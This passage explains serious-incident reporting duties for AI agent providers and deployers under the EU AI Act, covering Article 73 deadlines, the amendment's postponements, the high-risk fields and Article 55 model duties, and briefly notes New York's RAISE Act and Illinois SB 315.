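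Under Article 73, a provider has to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if the incident may have caused a death and two days for a widespread infringement, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The law firm Freshfields says the provider's duties pass to the deployer if the deployer can't reach the provider, which includes getting no answer within 24 hours.

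The amendment postponed the main high-risk duties for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. But according to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so the reporting duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It may have little practical effect yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part.

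The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems that were already in use before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The provision doesn't specify whether replacing an agent's model would count as a significant design change, which matters a lot for products that change models several times a year.

These duties apply to a system because of its use, not simply because it is an agent. The amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the high-risk fields. The agent that conducts job interviews would probably qualify, but paying suppliers doesn't obviously fit any of these fields.

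Providers normally report to a national authority, but in many cases they report to the EU's AI Office if the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty under Article 55 to track, document and report serious incidents. That duty applies even if the agent's use isn't high-risk, but it falls on the model's developer, not the invoice company.

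New York's RAISE Act is aimed at large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, so it could apply to the supplier of the invoice agent's model but probably not to a company that only uses the agent. A company that does business in Illinois should check the current text of that state's SB 315 to see who has to report and which systems it covers.
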